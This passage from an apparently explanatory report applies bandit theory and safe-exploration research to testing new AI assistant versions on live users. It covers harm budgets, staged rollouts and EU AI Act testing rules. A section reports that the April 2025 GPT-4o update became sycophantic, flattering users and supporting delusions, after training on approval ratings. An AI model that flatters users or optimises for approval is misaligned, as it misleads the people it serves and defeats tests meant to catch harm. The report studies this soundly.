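Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, study how to allocate such tests efficiently among several options. Their learner may sample unsafe options and only has to make a good choice at the end, which suits tests that expose no one to harm. It rejects an option as either unsafe or inferior, whichever takes less evidence to establish. For example, it rejects a nearly optimal option that is far over the safety limit as unsafe, and a poor option just over the limit as inferior. The final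 choice may still exceed the limit by up to a tolerance that the learner sets in advance.

Another possibility is to make each version adjustable. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, consider a trial of several drugs in which results for one drug reveal nothing about the others. The experimenter knows a safe low dose of each drug and knows that harm rises with the dose, but no faster than a certain rate. The algorithm raises each dose as the evidence allows and drops a drug once the evidence shows that another is more effective when each is given at its best safe dose. In their most general model, Wang and colleagues had to allow doses slightly above the safety limit to guarantee finding the best drug.

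A low dose of an AI system has to reduce the risk in each session. Giving the candidate a small share of traffic doesn't do this, because each user who gets it still bears its full risk. Suppose the operator knows that the candidate harms at most 10 users in 10,000, and that the harm rate is proportional to the share of medical questions it answers. If it answers a tenth of them and refuses the rest, its harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000, so the operator can start there without breaking the limit.

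Evidence accumulates more slowly at a lower dose. If the candidate's harm rate is 2 in 10,000 at full dose, it is 0.2 in 10,000 at a tenth of the dose, and the bound implies 4.17 million sessions instead of the 417,000 it implied under a penalty. The test still harms about 83 people, because each harm provides as much evidence as before. The low dose spreads that harm over ten times as many users and keeps each user's risk within the limit.

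This works only if the refused questions would have caused at least a proportionate share of the harm. A filter that blocks harmless questions and lets dangerous ones through could leave the harm rate almost unchanged.

Within a single version, continuity is easier to justify. If a filter scores each answer and blocks those above a threshold, raising the threshold slightly releases only the answers that score between the old threshold and the new one. The operator can count these without showing them to anyone. Even if every one did harm, the overall harm rate could rise by no more than the share of sessions that contain them. With the incumbent's margin of 0.5 per 10,000, the operator could safely release answers in 1 session out of 20,000. But this guarantee is for a user picked at random. Someone who asks one of the newly answered questions could face a much higher risk, so a limit that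 applies to each session given its topic would still rule out the first increase in the threshold.

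## Bad runs and harm that cannot be undone

Regret is an average over every way a trial could turn out, but an operator goes through only one of them. If the trial shuts down the service or kills someone, a low average does not make up for it.

### An unlucky start

Suppose the operator uses KL-UCB to choose between versions A and B, which again solve 90% and 80% of users' problems. For each version, this policy computes an upper estimate, the highest success rate that the version's record does not rule out, and it runs the version with the higher estimate. If A fails in each of its first k sessions, its upper estimate in round t is 1 − t^(−1/k). B's soon settles close to 80%, so A gets its next session only when t^(−1/k) falls below about 0.2, around round 5^k.

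A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing six times in a row. If it does, the operator doesn't use it again until about round 15,625. Using B in all the other rounds up to then leaves about 1,560 more problems unsolved than using A throughout. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a loss of 22 problems for a trial of this length. Each further failure makes the run ten times less likely but the delay five times longer. The chance that A stays out of use for x rounds therefore falls only as x^(−1.43), where 1.43 is ln 10 / ln 5.

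Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that this is the correct exponent for KL-UCB and that no policy attaining the Lai–Robbins bound can have a larger one. Large regret is more likely with many kinds of continuous results. With normally distributed scores, the chance that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x. No policy with logarithmic regret can have a much heavier tail, because a much greater chance of losing an amount proportional to n would by itself make average regret grow faster than ln n.

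A policy could also fail by overrating an inferior arm, but this mistake is much less likely to last. The arm would have to give misleadingly good results over a number of rounds proportional to n, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The policy can keep underrating the best arm after only about ln n rounds of misleadingly bad results, because it then stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake.

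A new version that is better than the incumbent is at risk if it happens to do harm in its first few sessions. An incumbent with a long record is already past its start, so it does not face this risk.

These tails get even heavier if the policy's assumptions about the arms are slightly wrong. If KL-UCB assumes normally distributed scores with half their true variance, the chance of a regret above x falls like 1/√x, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as √n. Streaks have a similar effect. For two arms with success rates of 80% and 70%, Fan and Glynn calculated that the chance falls like 1/x^1.34 when results are independent. If the better arm instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the chance falls like 1/x^0.58 and expected regret grows at least about as fast as n^0.42. An assistant could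 easily have such streaks, for example when an outage in one of its tools spoils many sessions in a row.

### The price of fewer bad runs

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Their version of KL-UCB divides all evidence by 1 + b, where the operator chooses b. If b is 1, six early failures keep A out of use only until about round 125. The tail exponent doubles, and so does the expected number of uses of each inferior arm. For the candidate that is four times as harmful as the incumbent, the bound over 10 million sessions would rise from about 25 people harmed to about 50.

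They also proved that any policy whose tail exponent is at least 1 + b for every set of rates must use each inferior arm at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. The extra trials also give the operator some protection against wrong assumptions. With normally distributed scores, regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

Even so, the chance of a very bad run falls only as a power of n. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, call a policy light-tailed if the chance of regret proportional to n shrinks exponentially in some power of n, even for the least favourable rates. They prove that no consistent policy is light-tailed.

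Simchi-Levi and colleagues' own policy gives up consistency. Ordinary UCB adds a margin to each arm's average that is proportional to √(ln n / N), where N is the number of times the policy has used that arm. Their policy uses √(n ln n) / N instead, which is √(n/N) times larger. This margin is very large at first, so the policy keeps testing all the arms for on the order of √n rounds whatever the results. It then shrinks faster than the usual margin, so the policy commits more firmly later. In the worst case, expected regret is still of order √(n ln n), and the chance of a regret proportional to n falls like e^(−c√n) for some constant c. No policy with worst-case expected regret close to √n can improve on the √n in that exponent.

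The increase in regret is very large when the arms are easy to tell apart. One variant of their policy uses all arms equally and drops an arm once another is clearly better. With the constants from their regret guarantee and 10 million sessions, it would use B for about 254,000 sessions before dropping it, compared with 363 in the Lai–Robbins formula. About 25,000 problems would go unsolved instead of 36.

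The trade-off is worse when harms are rare. The harm rates of the incumbent and the candidate are so close that the policy would still be splitting the sessions evenly at the end of the trial. It would harm 750 extra people, compared with 19 under the formula. Serving the candidate in every session would harm 1,500 extra people, so the operator would be accepting half of that harm for certain to avoid a small chance of all of it.

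Intermediate choices accept some increase in expected regret in return for safety, and *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out how much safety each increase can provide. If expected regret for fixed rates is allowed to grow like n^β, the chance of a large regret can fall about as fast as e^(−n^β), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, but no faster. Reaching that rate requires knowing n in advance. Otherwise, the chance of a regret above x can fall only about as fast as e^(−x^β).

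### When a bad run ends the trial

In all these models, even the unluckiest player keeps playing to the end. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, the player starts with a budget, each round adds or subtracts up to one unit, and play stops for good when the budget runs out. One of the paper's examples is a drug trial that ends if bad results reach a level set by an ethics committee.

Suppose a single arm wins one unit 60% of the time and loses one unit 40% of the time. Let r be the chance that the player's total ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the player loses the next round, or the player wins it and later falls by two units, which has a chance of r². So

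r = 0.4 + 0.6 × r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies because wins are more common than losses. A player with a budget of 5 has to fall by one unit five times, so the chance of ruin is (2/3)^5, or about 13%. A budget of 10 lowers it to 1.7%.

Most of the risk of ruin comes early, because a player who survives gains 0.2 units a round on average and soon has a comfortable reserve. A player who is ruined early loses the chance to win about 2 million units over 10 million rounds, so each extra percentage point in the chance of ruin lowers the expected winnings by about 20,000 units.

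The player now has a second arm that wins only 40% of the time, and doesn't know which arm is which. A rival who by luck uses the better arm from the start has a 13.2% chance of ruin. A player who uses the worse arm once, and the better arm ever after, has a 15.4% chance. That one mistake lowers average earnings by about 44,000 units over 10 million rounds, compared with 0.4 units in the classical problem. Any rule for choosing the first arm will pick the worse one at least half the time under one of the two possible orders of the arms. Under that order, the player earns at least 22,000 units less than the rival on average, and this shortfall grows in proportion to n.

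*The Survival Bandit Problem* proves that for every policy, there are some arms and some rival policy for which the shortfall is proportional to n, so no policy can have sublinear regret against every rival. The paper therefore aims for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no rival does at least as well for all possible arms and better for some.

### Dividing the budget among the arms

The chance of ruin has a lower bound of the same kind. Divide the budget B into shares, one for each arm, and calculate the chance that each arm would lose its share if the player used only that arm. For results of −1, 0 or +1, the bound is the product of these chances:

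chance of ruin = product over arms of min(1, (chance of −1 / chance of +1)^(arm's share))

Some policies have a lower chance of ruin than this for particular arms, but any such policy has a higher chance of ruin for other arms. The result does not cover arms that never lose.

If the player splits a budget of 10 units equally between the arms, the 60% arm has a 13% chance of losing its five units, and the 40% arm is certain to lose its five if the player keeps using it. The chance of losing everything is therefore 13%, compared with 1.7% for a player who knew which arm was better and could risk the whole budget on it. If the player instead guessed which arm was better and gave it eight units and the other two, the chance of losing everything would be 3.9% if the guess was right and 44% if it was wrong.

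A player can reach the bound by using each arm only while some of its share is left. Ruin then requires every arm to lose its full share, whatever order the player uses them in. This strategy has the same weakness as in Fan and Glynn's bad runs. An unlucky start can exhaust the best arm's share, and the player may then spend the rest of the trial with a poorer arm that is good enough to survive.

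The paper's Pareto-optimal policy, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, relaxes this rule as the player gets richer:

1. Divide the starting budget as equally as possible among the arms.
2. In each round, apply UCB to the arms that have not used up their shares.
3. Each time the player's total funds pass another multiple of B² × ln n, treat them as a new, larger budget and divide it again. Arms that had dropped out can then return.

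With a budget of 5 units and 10 million rounds, the first increase comes at about 400 units, when ruin is very unlikely. The policy's chance of ruin is therefore almost the same as with fixed shares. If the policy survives, its average reward per round approaches that of the best arm. The paper proves Pareto-optimality for results of −1, 0 and +1, and conjectures that it also holds for other results between −1 and +1.

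In a simulation with three arms, a budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds, the most profitable arm was not the safest. Always using it would lead to ruin about 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an arm that gained half as much per round. With the budget split equally among the arms, the bound on the probability of ruin is 6.4%. Over 200 runs, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE ended in ruin 4.5% of the time, ordinary UCB 10% and a form of Thompson sampling 30%. Two hundred runs are too few to establish small differences, but Thompson sampling was clearly riskier than the other two.

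The survival bandit describes an investor's risk better than a patient's. Successes add to its budget, so a service that has helped many users could harm more of them before it had to stop. But some incidents end a service regardless of its record.

Suppose the incumbent can never cause an incident that closes the service, but each session with the candidate has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing one. The Lai–Robbins formula gives the candidate 127,000 of 10 million sessions, so testing has about a 1.3% chance of closing the service. If the operator does the testing near the start and the incumbent solves 80% of problems, the expected loss is about 100,000 solved problems. With ten times as many sessions, the chance rises only to about 1.5%, because the number of tests grows logarithmically. The expected loss, however, exceeds 1.1 million solved problems, because an early closure would forfeit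 about ten times as many sessions.

### Agents that have to try everything

An agent acting in the world can come to harm in many more ways than an operator choosing between two versions. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents in environments that never restart, may contain traps and can respond to everything the agent has done so far. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually acts as well as possible from its current position.

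This standard is lenient in that an agent stuck in a trap where no action earns anything counts as optimal, because nobody could do better from there. But Cohen and colleagues proved that even this standard leads to disaster if the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards for ever. Under a slightly stricter version, any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated. They argue that a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself, so one that has lost this ability has lost many others too.

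The proof resembles the one for the Lai–Robbins bound. Suppose the agent tries some dangerous plan a hundred times and then never again. Another environment could be identical up to that point but give maximal rewards forever after a 101st attempt. The agent has no evidence against this environment and has to be optimal there too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and that chance tends to zero as the number of attempts grows.

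One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. Never testing the idea meant accepting that they might be missing a huge benefit, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do.

A consistent bandit policy has a mild form of the same problem, because it never stops testing inferior arms, but the problem takes an extremely long time to matter. With a 1 in 10 million chance of closure per session, the testing required by the formula would lead to one expected closure only over more than 10^550 sessions. In practice, the danger in that example is the 1.3% chance near the start. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives no timescale, so it does not show that a real agent would meet disaster within any particular period.

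The agent can avoid irreversible harm if it does not have to do well in every conceivable environment. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that starts with probabilities for different environments and updates them as it learns. It may eventually conclude that further exploration is not worth the risk, which they consider reasonable. But it may then miss a large reward, and whether it stops in time depends on the probabilities it started with.

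### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Its own choices maximise expected reward given what it has learned. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the result. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The mentor need not be optimal, but must be someone who would not cause the disasters in question.

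A simpler arrangement would let the mentor veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this method when it works. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to think of, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

Mentee is an idealised design because it has to update probabilities over every computable environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this calculation with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. It tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the trial.

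A low average risk per session is not enough to prevent catastrophe over a long trial. If each of 10 million sessions has a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them without one is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe for the whole trial to shrink to zero as the trial gets longer.

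They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The agent does not need to know L. This assumption lets the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, as the link between settings does in safe exploration.

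If an agent relies on similarity alone and asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent also has to know a class of rules that is simple enough to learn and contains the mentor's rule.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant knows a doctor sends patients to hospital above some fixed temperature, but doesn't know which temperature. It can ask the doctor whenever a patient's temperature lies between the highest one for which the doctor has advised staying at home and the lowest one for which the doctor has chosen hospital. If temperatures are spread evenly over a range with the cut-off in the middle, the number of questions grows like 2 ln n, where n is the number of cases. The assistant will ask only about 32 times in 10 million cases and never make a mistake. But an adversary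 who chose the patients could always pick a temperature inside the doubtful range, and the assistant would have to ask every time.

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee under either of two conditions. The first is that the class is so simple that even an adversary could force only a limited number of mistakes in ordinary learning, which is not true of temperature cut-offs. The second allows more complicated classes, including cut-offs, but requires that situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated on a few cases. Under either condition, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also falls to zero.

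### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent could avoid catastrophe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward. Its example of the difficulty is a choice between an action that leads to high reward for ever and one that leads to low reward for ever. An agent with no other information can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot then switch.

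Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this comparison counts everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. Both the agent's regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if the agent never sees the same situation twice and nobody resets it. The proof relies on showing that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe throughout the 2024 model's class of problems also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

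The guarantee takes effect very slowly when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes k numbers, the regret bound grows like the number of steps to the power (2k + 1)/(2k + 2). Reducing the guaranteed average loss per step by a factor of ten therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps when k is 1, and 10^22 times as many when k is 10. Describing a conversation with an assistant would take far more than ten numbers.

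Similarity is also harder to judge between conversations than between temperatures. Two questions about medication may differ only in the name of one drug and still need opposite answers. The assumption can hold if the measure of distance puts such questions far apart, but the agent will then find more situations unfamiliar and ask more often.

A mentor would not directly solve the operator's original problem, because no doctor can tell by looking at two versions of an assistant which one harms 1 user in 5,000 and which harms 1 in 20,000. But a doctor may well know what to tell a particular patient, so the operator could send unfamiliar medical questions to a doctor and let the candidate answer the rest. The guarantee would then compare the candidate's results with the doctor's, which include any harm the doctor's advice does.

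## How AI systems are tested on live users

A bandit policy chooses an arm for every session and, if it is consistent, never permanently stops trying any arm. Companies that release AI systems work more like the factory inspectors in Robbins's lecture. They try a new version on some of their users, then on more, and after a few days or weeks either give it to everyone or withdraw it.

### From staff to the public

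OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests new versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI runs a new model on sets of test prompts, and experienced staff talk to it in what they informally call "vibe checks". Safety tests can block the release at this point. In 2025 these mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. The model then goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which one group gets the new version and another keeps the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users prefer when shown them side by side, and patterns of use. If the new model does well, the company extends it to everyone, watches the results and, if necessary, goes back to the old version.

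Some models also spend a period in use by staff only, as did the model for long-running tasks that OpenAI paused in 2026.

Companies were releasing software updates to a growing share of users before AI assistants existed. Apple's App Store can release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, and Google's equivalent lets developers set the pace. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, treat such a phased release as a series of A/B tests in which the new version's share grows. Their target share is one half, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. Increasing the share slowly exposes fewer people to a faulty version but delays a good one, and these delays add up for a company that releases thousands of features a year. According to Li and colleagues, many firms' guidelines on the pace are improvised and hard to turn into a schedule.

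### A release with a loss budget

Li and colleagues propose an algorithm that sets the size of each stage. The loss for each user who gets the new version is the difference between their result, such as a satisfaction score, and the result they would have had with the old version. The algorithm can't observe the second result, so it estimates it from the users who kept the old version. The operator sets a budget, the largest total loss it will accept, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Li and colleagues call exceeding the budget "ruin", although the budget is only an accounting limit.

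1. Divide δ among the stages. With ten stages and a δ of 5%, an equal division gives each stage 0.51%, because 0.9949 to the power 10 is about 0.95.
2. Estimate each version's average result from all earlier stages, along with the uncertainty. Before the first stage, the operator supplies a guess, which can be very vague.
3. Predict the total loss by the end of the next stage if m users get the new version. The prediction is a bell curve whose centre and width depend on m.
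4. Find the largest m for which the chance of exceeding the budget is no more than the stage's part of δ. This only requires solving a quadratic equation.
5. Give the new version to that many users, but never to more than half. If no m is small enough, give it to nobody.
6. Record the results and go back to step 2.

In one set of simulations, each of ten stages has 500 users, the budget is 500 units and δ is 5%. One user's result typically varies by about 3 units, but at the start either version's average could easily be 10 units away from the guess. The predicted loss from giving the new version to m users then has a standard deviation of √(200m² + 20m). To keep the chance of losing more than 500 units at 0.51%, the standard deviation can be at most 195, so the first stage can give 13 users the new version. The second stage can give it to 139 users if those 13 do one unit worse on average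 than the users of the old version, or to the maximum of 250 if they do one unit better.

The group grows even after a bad result because the operator now expects to lose about one unit per user, whereas before the first stage it had to allow for a loss of more than 30. The algorithm expands the test as fast as the budget allows and leaves the operator to judge the new version.

If results are normally distributed and each version's average stays constant, the total loss stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. In 5,000 simulated releases with a δ of 5%, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, and the rate was similar for several non-normal distributions. The protection failed when the new version became one unit worse at every stage, because the algorithm based the size of each stage on earlier, better results.

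Li and colleagues also studied a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating the individual results from group statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a budget in mind, but it roughly matched what the algorithm would have chosen with a budget of 1,500 units, only 400 of them available in the early stages, and a δ of 1%. An informal schedule can thus imply an unstated tolerance for loss.

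For the operator of the assistant, the loss would be the number of extra people harmed. If the operator set a limit of 10, it could run the candidate for about 67,000 sessions, which would provide about 8.5 units of evidence that the candidate is more harmful than the incumbent. For a total of 10 million sessions, the Lai–Robbins argument requires about 16 units.

Rare harm also makes the algorithm's estimates unreliable. The candidate has an 82% chance of harming nobody in its first 1,000 sessions. If that happened and the operator estimated the spread of results from those sessions, as Li and colleagues suggest, the estimate would be zero. The algorithm would then treat the candidate as certainly harmless and give it half of all sessions at the next stage. To prevent this, the operator would have to set the spread by hand or use a model designed for rare events. Li and colleagues offer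 an extension to results that are not normally distributed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

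OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday thought the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users in the live A/B test seemed to like the updated model, and most of the offline tests looked good. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no test that could block a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

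The A/B test measured users' approval, and the update had added a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Training had therefore pushed the model towards winning approval, which the test then counted as success. With more users, the test would have supported the wrong version even more strongly. This problem is worse than the unreported harms considered earlier, which slow learning but leave the safer version looking safer.

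Ratings also come too soon to reflect an answer's later effects, since a user may enjoy a flattering answer today and act on it next month. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised that problems with deception, hallucination or personality could block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or staff's impressions. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early testing phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. Most of these changes affect what the company counts as evidence of harm, which can't be decided by calculating a sample size.

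### Late reports and daily decisions

Even with the right measure, a release differs from the bandit model because results arrive late and the operator makes only a few decisions. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, and the operator gives the candidate 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of sessions on seven successive days. The operator reviews the results every evening and withdraws the candidate once there are about 16 units of evidence that it is more harmful than the incumbent. With typical results, gathering that much evidence takes 127,000 candidate sessions.

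The candidate reaches that number on the fourth day. By that evening it has had 180,000 sessions and harmed 36 people. It would have harmed 25 if the operator could have stopped it at once. If every harm takes three days to be discovered, the operator doesn't have the fourth day's results until the seventh evening, when every user has the candidate.

| Release plan | Harmed if reports arrive at once | Harmed if reports arrive three days late |
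|---|---|---|
| Everyone from the first day | 200 | 800 |
| Seven-day expansion | 36 | 376 |
| 1% of sessions until the verdict | 26 | 32 |

Delay is so damaging in the second plan because the candidate's total sessions more than double every day. Holding its share at 1% almost removes the problem, but a better candidate would also have to stay at 1% for about two weeks. The algorithm of Li and colleagues assumes that the results of one stage are in before the next begins, so each stage should last at least as long as the harms take to appear. OpenAI's two days of monitoring could detect flattery, but not a decision that a user regretted a month later.

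Operators who make few decisions need not do much worse than those who make many, if they time them well. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) describes research on batched bandits, which looks for the fewest decisions a learner needs to do nearly as well as one who decides after every result. In the example, reviewing results daily instead of continuously adds 11 harms to the seven-day expansion but only one to the 1% test.

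### Users who change and users who affect one another

In the bandit model, each version has a fixed harm rate, but a real assistant's harm rate changes as people ask it different things. OpenAI reports that by the time of the withdrawn update, people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If all of the incumbent's harm came from medical questions and their share of sessions doubled, its harm rate would rise from 0.5 in 10,000 to the limit of 1 in 10,000, even though nobody had changed the incumbent.

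An A/B test gives some protection against changes in what users ask, because both versions face the same change at the same time. If the new mix of questions doubles both harm rates, the candidate is still four times as harmful as the incumbent. A comparison with a fixed limit lacks this protection. The incumbent's long record, which made it the safe choice in earlier sections, may not reflect its current users.

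Das and colleagues allow for a milder form of change. Their example is a group of farmers who try new fertilisers or seeds over several seasons. Conditions vary from season to season, and farmers differ in how much they value outcomes such as a stable yield or low water use. Every recommendation should earn nearly as much on average as a baseline policy would for that farmer. After n recommendations, the algorithm's regret is of order (ln n)², and the expected number of recommendations that fall below the baseline is constant up to logarithmic factors in n. These results require that changing conditions affect only how much results vary, not each treatment's average effect. A shift towards medical questions would violate that requirement.

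Li and colleagues assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's results, as do Das and colleagues. This assumption often fails for an AI assistant, whose answers can affect people other than the user. A parent may ask about a child's fever, or a programmer may publish faulty code that other people run. If the injured person is not a user, the harm may not appear in either group's record.

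If the injured person is another user, the harm can count against the wrong version. Suppose the operator splits sessions evenly, and half of each version's harm falls on another user at random. The candidate's group would then show about 1.6 harms per 10,000 sessions and the incumbent's about 0.9. A true fourfold difference would appear to be less than twofold, and each session with the candidate would provide only about a fifth as much evidence as before.

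### A new arm with every release

The Lai–Robbins bound applies to a fixed set of arms, but developers keep adding new ones. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each combined many small changes that the company had tested separately. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Testing changes separately therefore doesn't show whether the combined update is safe.

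Suppose the service has 100 million sessions a year and the operator tries a new candidate every 10 million sessions, or ten a year. Each candidate harms 2 users in 10,000, and the operator returns to the incumbent after rejecting it. The table compares this with a year in which the operator tries only one such candidate. The second row is for candidates that are more helpful than the incumbent, when breaching the safety limit carries only a penalty.

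| People harmed by candidates in a year, according to the formula | One candidate | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the incumbent | 29 | 253 |
| Compared with the safety limit | 95 | 834 |

Under the first comparison, a single candidate would have harmed 33 people after ten years, and a hundred successive candidates would have harmed about 2,530. Regret grows logarithmically within each release, but total regret grows in proportion to time when releases come at a steady rate. Trying twenty candidates a year instead of ten would nearly double the number of people harmed each year, to about 485, because halving the number of sessions per release hardly changes its logarithm.

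These figures assume that every candidate is worse than the incumbent, but developers release new versions because they expect some to be better. Ten bad candidates cause about 190 more harms in a year than the incumbent would have in the same sessions. One candidate that halved the incumbent's harm rate would prevent about 250 harms over the next 10 million sessions. Frequent releases can therefore reduce harm overall if enough of them make the service safer and not just more popular.

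### Consent and stopping rules

Medicine also has to learn from people whom the test may harm. Participants in clinical trials normally have to give informed consent, and many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee. The committee reviews the accumulating results at times fixed in advance, while the investigators don't see which treatment is ahead. It can recommend ending the trial because of harm, clear benefit or little prospect of a useful answer.

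Committees set strict thresholds because repeated looks at the data increase the risk of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and someone applies the usual 5% test at five evenly spaced points, at least one test will show a difference about 14% of the time.

The units of evidence used in this report avoid that problem when there are two definite hypotheses. The chance that the record will ever favour the false hypothesis by L units is at most e^(−L), however often anyone checks. The operator could therefore decide beforehand to withdraw the candidate once the record favours a harm rate of 2 in 10,000 over the incumbent's rate by 3 units. A candidate as safe as the incumbent would then have at most a 5% chance of being withdrawn. A candidate with four times the incumbent's harm rate would typically reach the threshold after about 24,000 sessions and five harms, on the second day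 of the seven-day expansion.

This rule has a fixed chance of wrongly dropping a good version, so it is not consistent in the sense of the Lai–Robbins theorem. But a company can revise a dropped version and test it again, and occasionally dropping a good one may well be acceptable if it means that about five people are harmed instead of 25.

A committee also separates the people who judge the results from those who want the release. In April 2025, OpenAI itself trained the model, ran the test, interpreted the results and decided to launch. By its own account, it made a judgement after seeing the results rather than applying a threshold set beforehand.

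The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the medical model for some systems. Article 60 applies when "high-risk" AI, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, is tested on people before it goes on the market. *Recital 141*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for special guarantees because such tests may have consequences for individuals. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, requires a written plan and approval from a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider is liable for any damage.

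Participants must give informed consent beforehand. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* lists what they must be told, including the purpose of the test and the inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Law enforcement is exempt from seeking consent if doing so would prevent the test, but then the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

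The Act also requires the provider to act immediately after a serious incident to reduce the danger, or else suspend or end the test. Serious incidents include death and serious harm to health, so advice that puts a user in hospital would probably qualify. A candidate that harmed 0.8 users in 10,000, which is within the operator's limit, would trigger this requirement about once every 12,500 sessions. The provider may continue the test after fixing the problem.

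Another condition is that people can reverse or disregard what the system recommends. A company can reverse its rejection of a job applicant, but a user can disregard medical advice only before acting on it.

The six-month maximum restricts how rare a harm such a test can detect. A thousand volunteers using the assistant once a day would provide about 180,000 sessions in that time. That is enough to reject the fourfold candidate in a comparison with the incumbent, but less than half of the 417,000 sessions needed for a comparison with the limit. The sessions would also not be independent, and volunteers may differ from other users, which could introduce the same bias as in offline tests.

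The European Union amended these rules with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation extended Article 60 to products such as toys and medical devices. The extended testing rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the main duties for finished high-risk systems start 16 months later than planned for sensitive uses and 12 months later for products.

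A new *Article 60a* lets member states allow similar tests of another group of products, including cars and aircraft. It keeps the conditions on consent, oversight and incidents, but not the condition that outputs be reversible. That condition would be hard to apply to a car's steering, but irreversible harm is also most likely in these tests. The states' rules must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

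Ordinary A/B tests of a general assistant probably fall outside Article 60. ChatGPT was already on the market when OpenAI tested the April update, and an assistant doesn't become a high-risk system just because some users ask it about their health. The users in that test would therefore probably not have had the right to informed consent that Article 61 gives job applicants in trials of recruitment software.

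### Tests outside the Act

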